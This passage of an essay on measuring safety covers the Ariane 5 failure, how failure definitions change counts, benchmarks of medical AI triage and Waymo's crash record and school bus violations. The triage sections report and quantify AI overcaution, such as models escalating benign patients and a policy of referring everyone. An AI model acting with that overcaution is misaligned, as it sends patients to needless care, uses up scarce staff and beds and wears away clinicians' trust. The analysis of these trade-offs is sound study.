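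3. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with an enormous range, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The value did not fit, and the program had no protection against an error in that conversion.
4. The specified response to such an error was to shut the unit down. With the same software in both, the two units shut down about one data cycle apart.

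The same software had worked on Ariane 4. To see how little that record was worth, let $x$ be a flight path, $Q(x)$ the probability that a launcher follows it, and $d(x)$ equal to 1 if the program fails dangerously on that path and 0 if it does not. The failure probability per flight is

$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\, d(x)$$

The program determines $d$, and the operational profile determines $Q$. Moving the software to Ariane 5 left $d$ unchanged but shifted nearly all the probability in $Q$ to paths on which the conversion overflowed, so $p$ went from close to 0 to close to 1. Even 4,603 perfect Ariane 4 flights would have supported a claim of 1 in 1,000 only for similar flights.

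This is an argument against misusing statistics, and defenders of statistical methods had already made it. Three years before Ariane 5 exploded, Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results from one environment cannot be used to predict a program's reliability in another. Daniels and Tudor cite Ariane 5 as evidence that even a small change of operational profile can be catastrophic. The two pairs disagree about statistical testing in general but agree about this case.

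The loss of Ariane 5 fits easily into the taxonomy. Engineers had left the rocket's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial units, which is an omission, and had kept an alignment requirement the new rocket did not need. Leveson treats the loss as evidence that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) presents it as a case study in system engineering. All three descriptions fit the facts, but none would have helped the engineers foresee the failure unless it led them to check the units against the new trajectory.

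The engineers tested the complete control loop, but with simulated outputs in place of the real inertial units. Later simulations reproduced the events inside the units, so a single test of the real units on an Ariane 5 trajectory would probably have revealed the problem. Thousands of tests are necessary only for rare failures, and nearly every flight on that trajectory would have triggered this one.

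Ariane 5 can't settle the whole dispute, because reliability and safety are nearly the same for a rocket in flight. It tests whether a good record in one setting can be relied on in another, and both sides say it can't without new evidence.

### Where the definition makes a difference

Whether the English reactor's computer "failed" depends mostly on how the word is defined. One engineer might call the freeze instruction a specification fault and another might call it an unsafe requirement, but both would rewrite the instruction. They don't need to agree on whether safety is an attribute of dependability or a separate discipline.

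The number of dangerous software failures depends on the definition of failure. Daniels and Tudor report that investigators have attributed no loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178 software that failed to implement its requirements. That excludes accidents in which the software did implement them, and they name Warsaw, the two 737 MAX crashes and an A320 that ran off a runway in São Paulo in 2007. In the São Paulo case, one thrust reverser was out of service and the pilot pulled only one lever into reverse, but a requirement prevented either reverser from deploying unless both levers were at idle or in reverse. The taxonomy classifies flawed requirements of this kind as faults and the harmful behaviour they produce as a failure, so under it the same flight history contains several dangerous failures instead of none.

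Daniels and Tudor report those accidents and conclude from them that requirements are the main weakness. But a regulator who saw only the first count could mistake evidence about coding for evidence about safety. Anyone reporting a failure rate needs to state what the testers counted as a failure and which operational profile they used.

The choice also affects where engineers look for danger. Rushby thinks people who start from dependability tend to respond to dangerous requirements by trying to improve requirements in general, but it may be more effective to start from the harm and work backwards. He describes how Leveson and a colleague did this for a spacecraft's flight and telemetry software. They assumed that the program had produced a dangerous output and traced what could have caused it. In two days they covered more than 1,250 lines of code and found a sequence that could have destroyed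 the spacecraft. An independent group had missed it in conventional testing. This was a single experiment by people promoting the method, but the danger they found was specific and could be removed.

Despite their interest in failure rates, Littlewood and Strigini also suggest that looking for dangerous failures, rather than every departure from required behaviour, may make an analysis easier and more trustworthy. Such an analysis does not produce a probability of failure, so a regulator who wants one still needs testing.

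## Medical advice from AI: accuracy against severity of harm

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Every wrong answer counts equally, so telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home lowers accuracy as much as sending someone with a cold to hospital. An engineer who counts only dangerous failures would record the missed heart attack and ignore the unnecessary hospital visit. Severity-weighted harm includes both errors but multiplies each by how much harm it does.

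### Two systems and 10,000 patients

Suppose 10,000 patients ask an AI system whether they need urgent care, and 500 of them have an emergency. Here are invented results for two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 96% |
| Missed emergencies | 40 | 5 |
| Needless referrals | 60 | 395 |
| Harm, if a missed emergency counts 100 and a needless referral 1 | 4,060 | 895 |

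With $m$ missed emergencies, $r$ needless referrals and a weight of $w$ on each missed emergency, the last row comes from

$$\text{harm} = w\,m + r$$

which is the general risk formula with counts in place of probabilities. If $w$ is 1, the formula simply counts errors, as accuracy does, and A looks better with 100 errors against 400. If $w$ is 100, A does more than four times as much harm as B. The ranking flips where

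$$40w + 60 = 5w + 395 \quad \Rightarrow \quad w = \frac{335}{35} \approx 9.6$$

B catches 35 more emergencies than A but makes 335 more needless referrals, or about 9.6 for each additional emergency caught. A is therefore the better system only if missing an emergency is less than about 9.6 times as bad as a needless referral. That is implausible for heart attacks, but it could be true in a clinic where a miss means that a rash lasts another week.

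Accuracy is especially misleading when emergencies are rare. A system that told all 10,000 patients to stay at home would be 95% accurate, one percentage point below B, and would miss all 500 emergencies.

### How doctors graded harm in NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist at Stanford for advice. For each case, the researchers listed actions a model might plausibly recommend, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 options across all cases. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9.

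| Rating | Meaning | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Appropriate | Omission: the model leaves it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 1 to 3 | Inappropriate | Commission: the model recommends it |

An error was more harmful the further the option's rating was from the middle of the scale: mild at 3 or 7, moderate at 2 or 8, and severe at 1 or 9. The researchers counted harm as severe only if all three doctors agreed, and otherwise moved it down a level.

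In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was two weeks away and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with protective medication and a slower infusion. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's advice as the weaker answer.

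The first version of the study covered 31 models. The worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. A control that always recommended only reassurance did so in about 29%, so even the worst model was safer than no intervention. In a 2026 revision that included newer models such as GPT-5.5, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. These figures estimate how often a patient could come to severe harm if a doctor treated the model's answer as complete and followed it, not how often patients were actually injured.

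Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors in the first version and over 80% in the revision. The test's design explains part of this. A program that picked options at random also made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission, probably because the cases offered more chances to leave out something vital than to recommend something seriously harmful. The grading software also often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. But the models' share was still well above the random program's, and omissions are hard for a doctor to catch because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

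Checking whether each recommendation is correct will not reveal omissions. The model o3 mini had the best score for avoiding doubtful recommendations, at 69.3%, but the worst for completeness. It recommended everything the doctors considered highly appropriate in only 28.2% of cases.

Scores on other benchmarks predicted safety only moderately well. Across the models, safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Each benchmark therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety scores (the square of the correlation). MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, had no significant correlation with safety. A hospital could use general benchmarks to rule out very weak models, but not to find the safest one.

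### Missed emergencies and overcaution in triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, then running on the GPT-5 mini model. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 60 patient descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied details such as race and access to care. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks or within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

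Where only one answer was right, ChatGPT Health chose it 66.2% of the time. It was too cautious in 24.8% of answers and not urgent enough in 9.0%. Two of the medical specialties show why the direction of error matters:

| Specialty | Accuracy | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal | 3.1% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Lung | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% |

The lung advice was more accurate than the gastrointestinal advice, but its errors were more dangerous. Wrong gastrointestinal answers sent people to a doctor unnecessarily, while wrong lung answers told patients with a worsening asthma attack that they could wait a day or two. Each row of the table covers only 32 answers, so the results are weak evidence about these specialties in general.

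The study became known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 answers. Of those 33, 28 concerned the asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers also tested four classic emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. The under-triage rate across both groups is 17%, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies the testers include.

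In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same descriptions to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original question format, the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

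Every free-text "miss" was a recommendation to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, and many included advice to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe. The category of missed emergencies therefore mixes errors of very different severity, as accuracy does, and weighting them all at 100 would exaggerate the harm.

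Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not retest ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. The Mount Sinai team behind the original study plans to evaluate updated versions, according to the institution's announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

A later test covers newer models. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), released in October by a company that builds clinical software, compares 20 models on 900 synthetic patients, 640 with a serious condition and 260 with a benign one. Each model read a summary of the patient's symptoms and history and decided whether the patient needed more than routine care. Cortico reports the two kinds of error separately:

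| Model | Serious patients missed | Benign patients escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resemble systems A and B. If half of all patients were serious, Haiku would be wrong about 16% of them and GPT-5.2 about 21%, so Haiku would be more accurate while missing over seven times as many serious patients. With a share $s$ of serious patients, the two models do equal harm when a miss is worse than a needless escalation by a factor of

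$$w = \frac{(1-s)(40.4-16.9)}{s\,(15.0-2.0)} \approx 1.8 \times \frac{1-s}{s}$$

When half the patients are serious, GPT-5.2 is better if missing a serious patient is at least 1.8 times as bad as escalating a benign one. When only one in 20 is serious, that figure rises to about 34, because there are many more benign patients for GPT-5.2 to escalate. The better model can therefore differ between clinics even if everyone agrees on how bad each error is.

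These error rates may not carry over to real clinics. Cortico excluded cases whose right answer was unclear from the summary, and an audit found that models gave unsafe answers almost twice as often on those cases as on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the 20 models tested, also wrote the reference answers that Cortico used to validate its scoring rules. This is a reason for caution about the order of the top five models, which are statistically indistinguishable anyway, but it matters less for a gap as large as the one between Haiku and GPT-5.2.

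### Referring everyone

A third system, C, could refer all 10,000 patients in the example. It would miss no emergencies, so it would rank first on that figure alone, but it would be useless because it would give the same advice whatever the patient's symptoms. C makes 9,500 needless referrals, so with weights of 100 and 1 it does 9,500 units of harm, more than A or B. C does less harm than A once a missed emergency counts more than 236 times as much as a needless referral, and less than B once it counts more than 1,821 times as much. A very high weight on missed emergencies therefore favours a system that gives every patient the same advice, even though such a weight may seem cautious.

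Cortico gives a score of 0 to a policy that escalates every patient with the same warning. A perfect model would score 100, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 73.5. In the first version of NOHARM, safety was highest among models that were moderately inclined to avoid doubtful recommendations, and lower among those that recommended very freely or very sparingly.

Needless referrals can also do serious harm when care is scarce. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains that these referrals divert staff and beds from sicker patients and can worsen crowding in emergency departments, which is associated with worse outcomes. Cortico adds that excessive alerts have eroded clinicians' trust in medical software for years. Like the nuisance alerts at Guam's airport, hundreds of needless referrals may lead a doctor to dismiss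 a real emergency.

This objection can be put into the example by raising the harm of each needless referral from 1 unit to $k$. A and B then do equal harm when

$$4{,}000 + 60k = 500 + 395k \quad \Rightarrow \quad k \approx 10.4$$

To reach that level, crowding would have to cause one harm as bad as a missed emergency for about every 11 needless referrals. That might happen in a hospital that is already overwhelmed, but it is unlikely in one with spare beds. $k$ also changes with the number of needless referrals. A health service might handle B's 395 with little trouble, while C's 9,500 would bring it to a halt.

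The doctors in NOHARM rated only medical harm to the patient in the case, not costs to the health system, so an unnecessary scan counts against a model only to the extent that it harms the patient.

### Choosing the weights

Doctors set the severity levels in NOHARM, but Wu and colleagues chose how much each level counts. In the 2026 version, a moderate harm counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe harm 24 times as much. The researchers tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes hardly altered the ranking of models. This makes the ranking more stable, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

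Cortico weights missing a patient with a serious condition 7 times as heavily as escalating a case needlessly. The weight is the ratio of the error rates accepted in triage research, about 35% over-triage to 5% under-triage. Cortico calls it provisional and says it does not measure relative harm. The accepted rates depend partly on what a service can achieve and afford, so their ratio is a weak basis for judging how much worse a missed patient is than a needless escalation.

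The number 7 is also easy to misread. Applied directly to the 10,000 patients, it gives A 340 units of harm and B 430, so A wins. But Cortico gives the serious patients as a group the same weight as the benign patients as a group. In the example there are 19 times as many patients without an emergency, so Cortico's method would make each missed emergency count

$$7 \times 19 = 133$$

times as much as each needless referral, and B would win easily.

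Neither set of weights came from patients, who may disagree with doctors and with each other. Someone who lives alone two hours from a hospital has good reason to accept more needless trips than someone who lives across the road from one. A hospital manager sees costs that neither patient sees.

Adding up weighted harms also assumes that enough small harms can outweigh a death. If a missed emergency that kills someone counts 100 and a needless referral counts 1, then 101 needless referrals are worse than the death. Many people would say that no number of needless referrals can be worse than a death. But a rule that never allows such a trade will always choose C, because C misses no emergencies. Health services already make these trades when they decide how many ambulances to run.

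One compromise is to set a limit on missed emergencies and then choose the system with the fewest needless referrals among those that meet it. With a limit of 10 missed emergencies per 10,000 patients, this method rules out A and ranks B above C. Someone still has to choose the limit, but nobody has to decide how many needless referrals are as bad as one death.

An average can hide a rare disaster even when everyone accepts the weights. Suppose B sees 10,000 patients a month and relies on a data feed that fails in one month out of 100, and in that month it misses all 500 emergencies. With a weight of 100, its average monthly harm becomes

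$$0.99 \times 895 + 0.01 \times 50{,}395 \approx 1{,}390$$

That is still only about a third of A's 4,060. The average would be almost the same if B missed five more emergencies every month, although a hospital would probably see 500 missed in one month as a catastrophe. A one-month trial would have a 99% chance of not including the failure, and its result would then be 895.

Misses can cluster by disease as well as by time. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each missed about 2% of Cortico's serious patients, which is 13 or 14 people. Eleven of those had pancreatic cancer, out of 25 such patients in the test, a miss rate of 44%. *IatroBench* (2026), which scores harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4, has a similar case. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in many scenarios but 4 in one about harm reduction, where none of the other five models scored above 2. That 4 comes from a single response, so it could be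 a fluke, but an average across scenarios would make it hard to notice.

### Where accuracy is enough

Accuracy is a good measure of harm when all the errors are about equally bad. If a system only assigns non-urgent patients to clinics, nearly every mistake leads to one extra visit, so counting mistakes is the same as adding up harm.

It is also usable when the more accurate system makes fewer errors of every kind. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 answers from each:

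| Model | Exact match with the reference | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 13.3% | 7.3% |

ChatGPT-5.5 has the lowest rates of both overcaution and missed urgency, so it ranks first however people weight the two errors. The differences in overcaution are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in missed urgency are probably real.

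Accuracy and safety don't always line up this way. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* reports on two symptom checkers and two older versions of ChatGPT, using the cases of 37 patients in an emergency department:

| System | Agreed with doctors | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 76% | 22% |
| WebMD | 70% | 19% |
| Ada | 62% | 14% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 59% | 41% |

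ChatGPT 3.5 was both the least accurate and the least safe. Among the other three, the more accurate systems gave unsafe advice more often. This could be chance, since there were so few patients and ChatGPT 4.0 gave eight unsafe answers to Ada's five. Even so, a hospital that chose the most accurate system would have picked the second least safe of the four.

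## Waymo: a low crash rate and repeated school bus violations

Injury counts measure harm directly, which avoids the main weakness of accuracy scores. Waymo compares its robotaxis' injury crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, and the robotaxis do very well. Over the same period, however, they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Those violations hardly affect the comparison, because it counts injury crashes.

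### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the following rates, which include crashes that were someone else's fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
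| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Because three is a small count, the long-run average could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be 84% below the human figure.

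Waymo's researchers built the human baseline in three steps:

1. They took police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.
3. For crashes with any injury, they raised the human rate to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police.

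Without the third step, the human rate would be $3.77 \times 0.68 \approx 2.56$ per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, when it compares its robotaxis with human drivers. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles have crashed. If a robotaxi covers 100 miles and then collides with somebody else's car, the company records one crash in 100 miles. Comparing crashes per mile would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although the robotaxi and both human drivers had each gone 100 miles before crashing.

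The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so comparing against it can show that Waymo's cars are safer than the traffic around them, but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The baseline also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

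The main independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. IIHS reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's own figure.

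Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, and it could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish theirs. It considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of robotaxis.

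*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage insurance claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. The reinsurer Swiss Re produced those figures with Waymo, so they are less independent than IIHS's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage, and its results are consistent with the claims data.

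Critics mostly question how far the results extend. Some safety advocates call the data incomplete (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. These are good reasons not to apply the figures to a rural highway in snow, but they do not explain an 80% reduction on the streets where Waymo drives.

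### Why injuries are better evidence than disengagements

Early research on automated cars often used data on disengagements, which occur when the system hands control back or a test driver takes over. The number of miles between disengagements is closer to a measure of reliability than of safety, because it shows how long the system drives without interruption. The number falls when a nervous test driver takes over early, even though this may prevent an accident, and it does not change when a car drives past a stopped school bus without a disengagement.

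Perception accuracy, the share of objects a car identifies correctly, doesn't cover what the car does after identifying them. An injury count includes harm from any cause, such as a missed pedestrian, a bad decision or a dangerous requirement. It is also a better measure of safety than a count of all collisions, because in 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

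The disadvantage of counting injuries is that a hazard adds nothing to the count until it hurts someone.

### From Atlanta to the recall

Drivers in Texas and Georgia must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, an unsupervised Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of such a bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop arm.

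NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the opening document, lists one incident and no injuries. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Most of the later reports came from Austin, whose school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

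Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. Its software predicted what other road users were about to do. A release dated 20 August had changed the method of prediction, and the software now sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
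3. A separate feature, meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, made the car move on.
4. The car passed the bus while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The software put staying out of the bus's way ahead of waiting for children to cross. Both are sensible requirements, but waiting for the children should have taken priority. A perception test could have missed this fault because the car had recognised the bus and responded to it. Testing the priority feature alone might also have missed it, because Waymo had used the feature before without this result.

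Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated the software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company announced a recall of these 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it five days later. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

By then there was evidence that the update had not solved the problem. At least five of the Austin violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to *Waymo school buses probe*. The school district asked the company to stop driving at the times children got on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient.

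### The remote worker's answer

The violations continued in January. On the morning of the 12th, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was loading children, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened:

1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
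2. Three other cars drove past the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, because the NTSB's account is preliminary and leaves the probable cause open. But the car in Austin was already in a safe position and moved after receiving a fast, wrong answer, which was more dangerous than a delay would have been. During San Francisco's power cut, by contrast, slow answers from remote staff left cars standing in traffic.

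If a car always accepts a worker's "No", then whenever it sends a question about a bus with active signals, its chance of passing illegally equals the worker's chance of being wrong. Waymo could reduce the chance of an illegal pass by also requiring the car to detect that the stop arms had folded back. A car that misread the arms might then wait too long behind a bus, which would usually be a much less harmful error.

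The recall dealt with the car's decision to get out of the way, and the January incident created the same hazard in a different way. A violation after November therefore shows that the software update was not enough to keep the cars behind stopped buses, without proving that the update failed to do what Waymo designed it to do.

### The inquiry in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating the cars. The total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*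 (2026). If the total includes the 12 incidents that led to citations before the update was complete, at least 13 happened afterwards.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). NHTSA has not yet decided whether the recall was adequate.

### Violations per mile and per bus

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. Most of the known violations happened between those dates. For illustration, 30 violations over those 100 million miles would be a rate of 0.3 per million miles.

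None of the 30 illegal passes involved a collision, so none appears in the crash table. If one had seriously injured a child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen only from about 3 to 4, and its reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to 93%. The reduction for all injuries would still have rounded to 82%. By contrast, on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). That crash counts because it meets Waymo's definition of an injury crash.

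A car can pass a stopped school bus only if it meets one, so the rate per mile is a product of two others:

$$\frac{\text{violations}}{\text{mile}} = \frac{\text{encounters}}{\text{mile}} \times \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{encounter}}$$

The first factor depends on where and when the car drives, and the second on how it behaves. A low rate per mile may therefore mean only that stopped buses are rare. With 30 violations in 100 million miles, the same record could describe very different behaviour:

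| Miles between encounters, on average | Encounters in 100 million miles | Share that ended in a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 30% |

Waymo's published crash data do not show which row is closest, because they omit how many times its vehicles encountered a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to report that number for each vehicle (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

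To calculate a useful rate, an analyst would need that number for each city and software version. The analyst would have to count violations from the cars' own recordings, because other counts depend on how each city detects them. Austin's buses have cameras, whereas in Atlanta someone has to see the car and report it. The analyst would also need to know which encounters involved a remote worker, to separate software mistakes from staff mistakes.

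A comparison with human drivers requires the same counts for them. Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations in a school year, mostly by human drivers, but human drivers also meet far more buses. The relative rate is

$$\frac{\text{Waymo's share of violations}}{\text{Waymo's share of encounters}}$$

Suppose Waymo's cars committed 20 of 4,000 violations, or 0.5%. If they made up 0.5% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, their violation rate was average, but if they made up only 0.05%, it was ten times the average. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that Waymo's record with school buses is "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and does not show the calculation, so data on how often Waymo's cars and other vehicles meet stopped buses are still needed to check it.

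Averaging over miles also mixes different versions of the software. The August 2025 release introduced the fault, so the miles driven before then were evidence about a program without it. Waymo had put a changed program on the same streets, and its earlier record no longer applied to the part that had changed. The same was true of Ariane 5, where the program was unchanged but the rocket was new. Waymo combines its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. That is reasonable for measuring injuries overall but poor for finding a new fault.

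### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles provide limited evidence. The earlier calculation for hours without a software failure also works for miles without a death, and using 95% confidence instead of 99% lowers the 4.6 in it to about 3. If human drivers cause deaths at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the number of miles $m$ that a car must cover without one to show that it is safer is

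$$m \ge \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

The US rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The distance needed is then

$$\frac{3}{1.4 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 214 \text{ million miles} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{3}{1.1 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 273 \text{ million miles}$$

Waymo's total falls within this range, but the formula applies only if nobody has died in a crash involving the cars. One death raises the 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to between 340 and 430 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries but does not report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison.

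The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, since it includes freeways and country roads. It counts deaths or fatal crashes, whereas Waymo's tables count vehicles. A proper local baseline could raise or lower the required distance.

A car with one-fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of failing this test, because 0.6 deaths would still be expected over the required distance. To show that its death rate was below one-fifth of the human rate, it would have to drive about five times as far, or up to 1.4 billion miles, without a death.

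Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate takes fewer miles to detect. In Waymo's baseline, human drivers have about 21 crashes with a serious injury or death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles are enough to show a large difference. A difference in serious injuries is indirect evidence about deaths, and good evidence only if the kinds of crash Waymo avoids are also the kinds that kill people.

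The same formula applies to Waymo's statement about citations. If its cars had met $n$ stopped buses since March without a violation, their violation rate per encounter would be below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This limit is 0.3% for 1,000 buses and 3% for 100. Police can issue citations only for violations they learn about, and schools close for the summer, so eight months without a citation may cover few recorded encounters.

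### Fewer injuries overall and a known hazard

Waymo argues that safety should be judged by how many people get hurt. When its cars were driving over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. It cites a RAND study that found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. A reader of Koopman's post similarly argues that a car with a few weaknesses is worth having if far fewer people die.

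The argument has real force against taking the cars off the road. Suppose that pausing Waymo's service around school bus times would remove 50,000 miles of driving a week in Austin, and that people drove those miles instead. At the city's rates of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.52 for Waymo, the pause would cause

$$0.05 \times (3.25 - 0.52) \approx 0.14$$

extra injury crashes a week, or one about every seven weeks. Most would be minor, and a car that hits a child crossing from a bus could do far more harm, so the answer depends on the weight given to severity and on the violation rate per bus that nobody has published.

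Koopman argues that a good average safety record does not excuse a hazard the company already knows about. He writes that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and that regulators should not wait for a child to die before acting. He suggests a points system for automated cars that could force a company to stop operating in certain conditions. He also mentions measures that would have kept most of the service running, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

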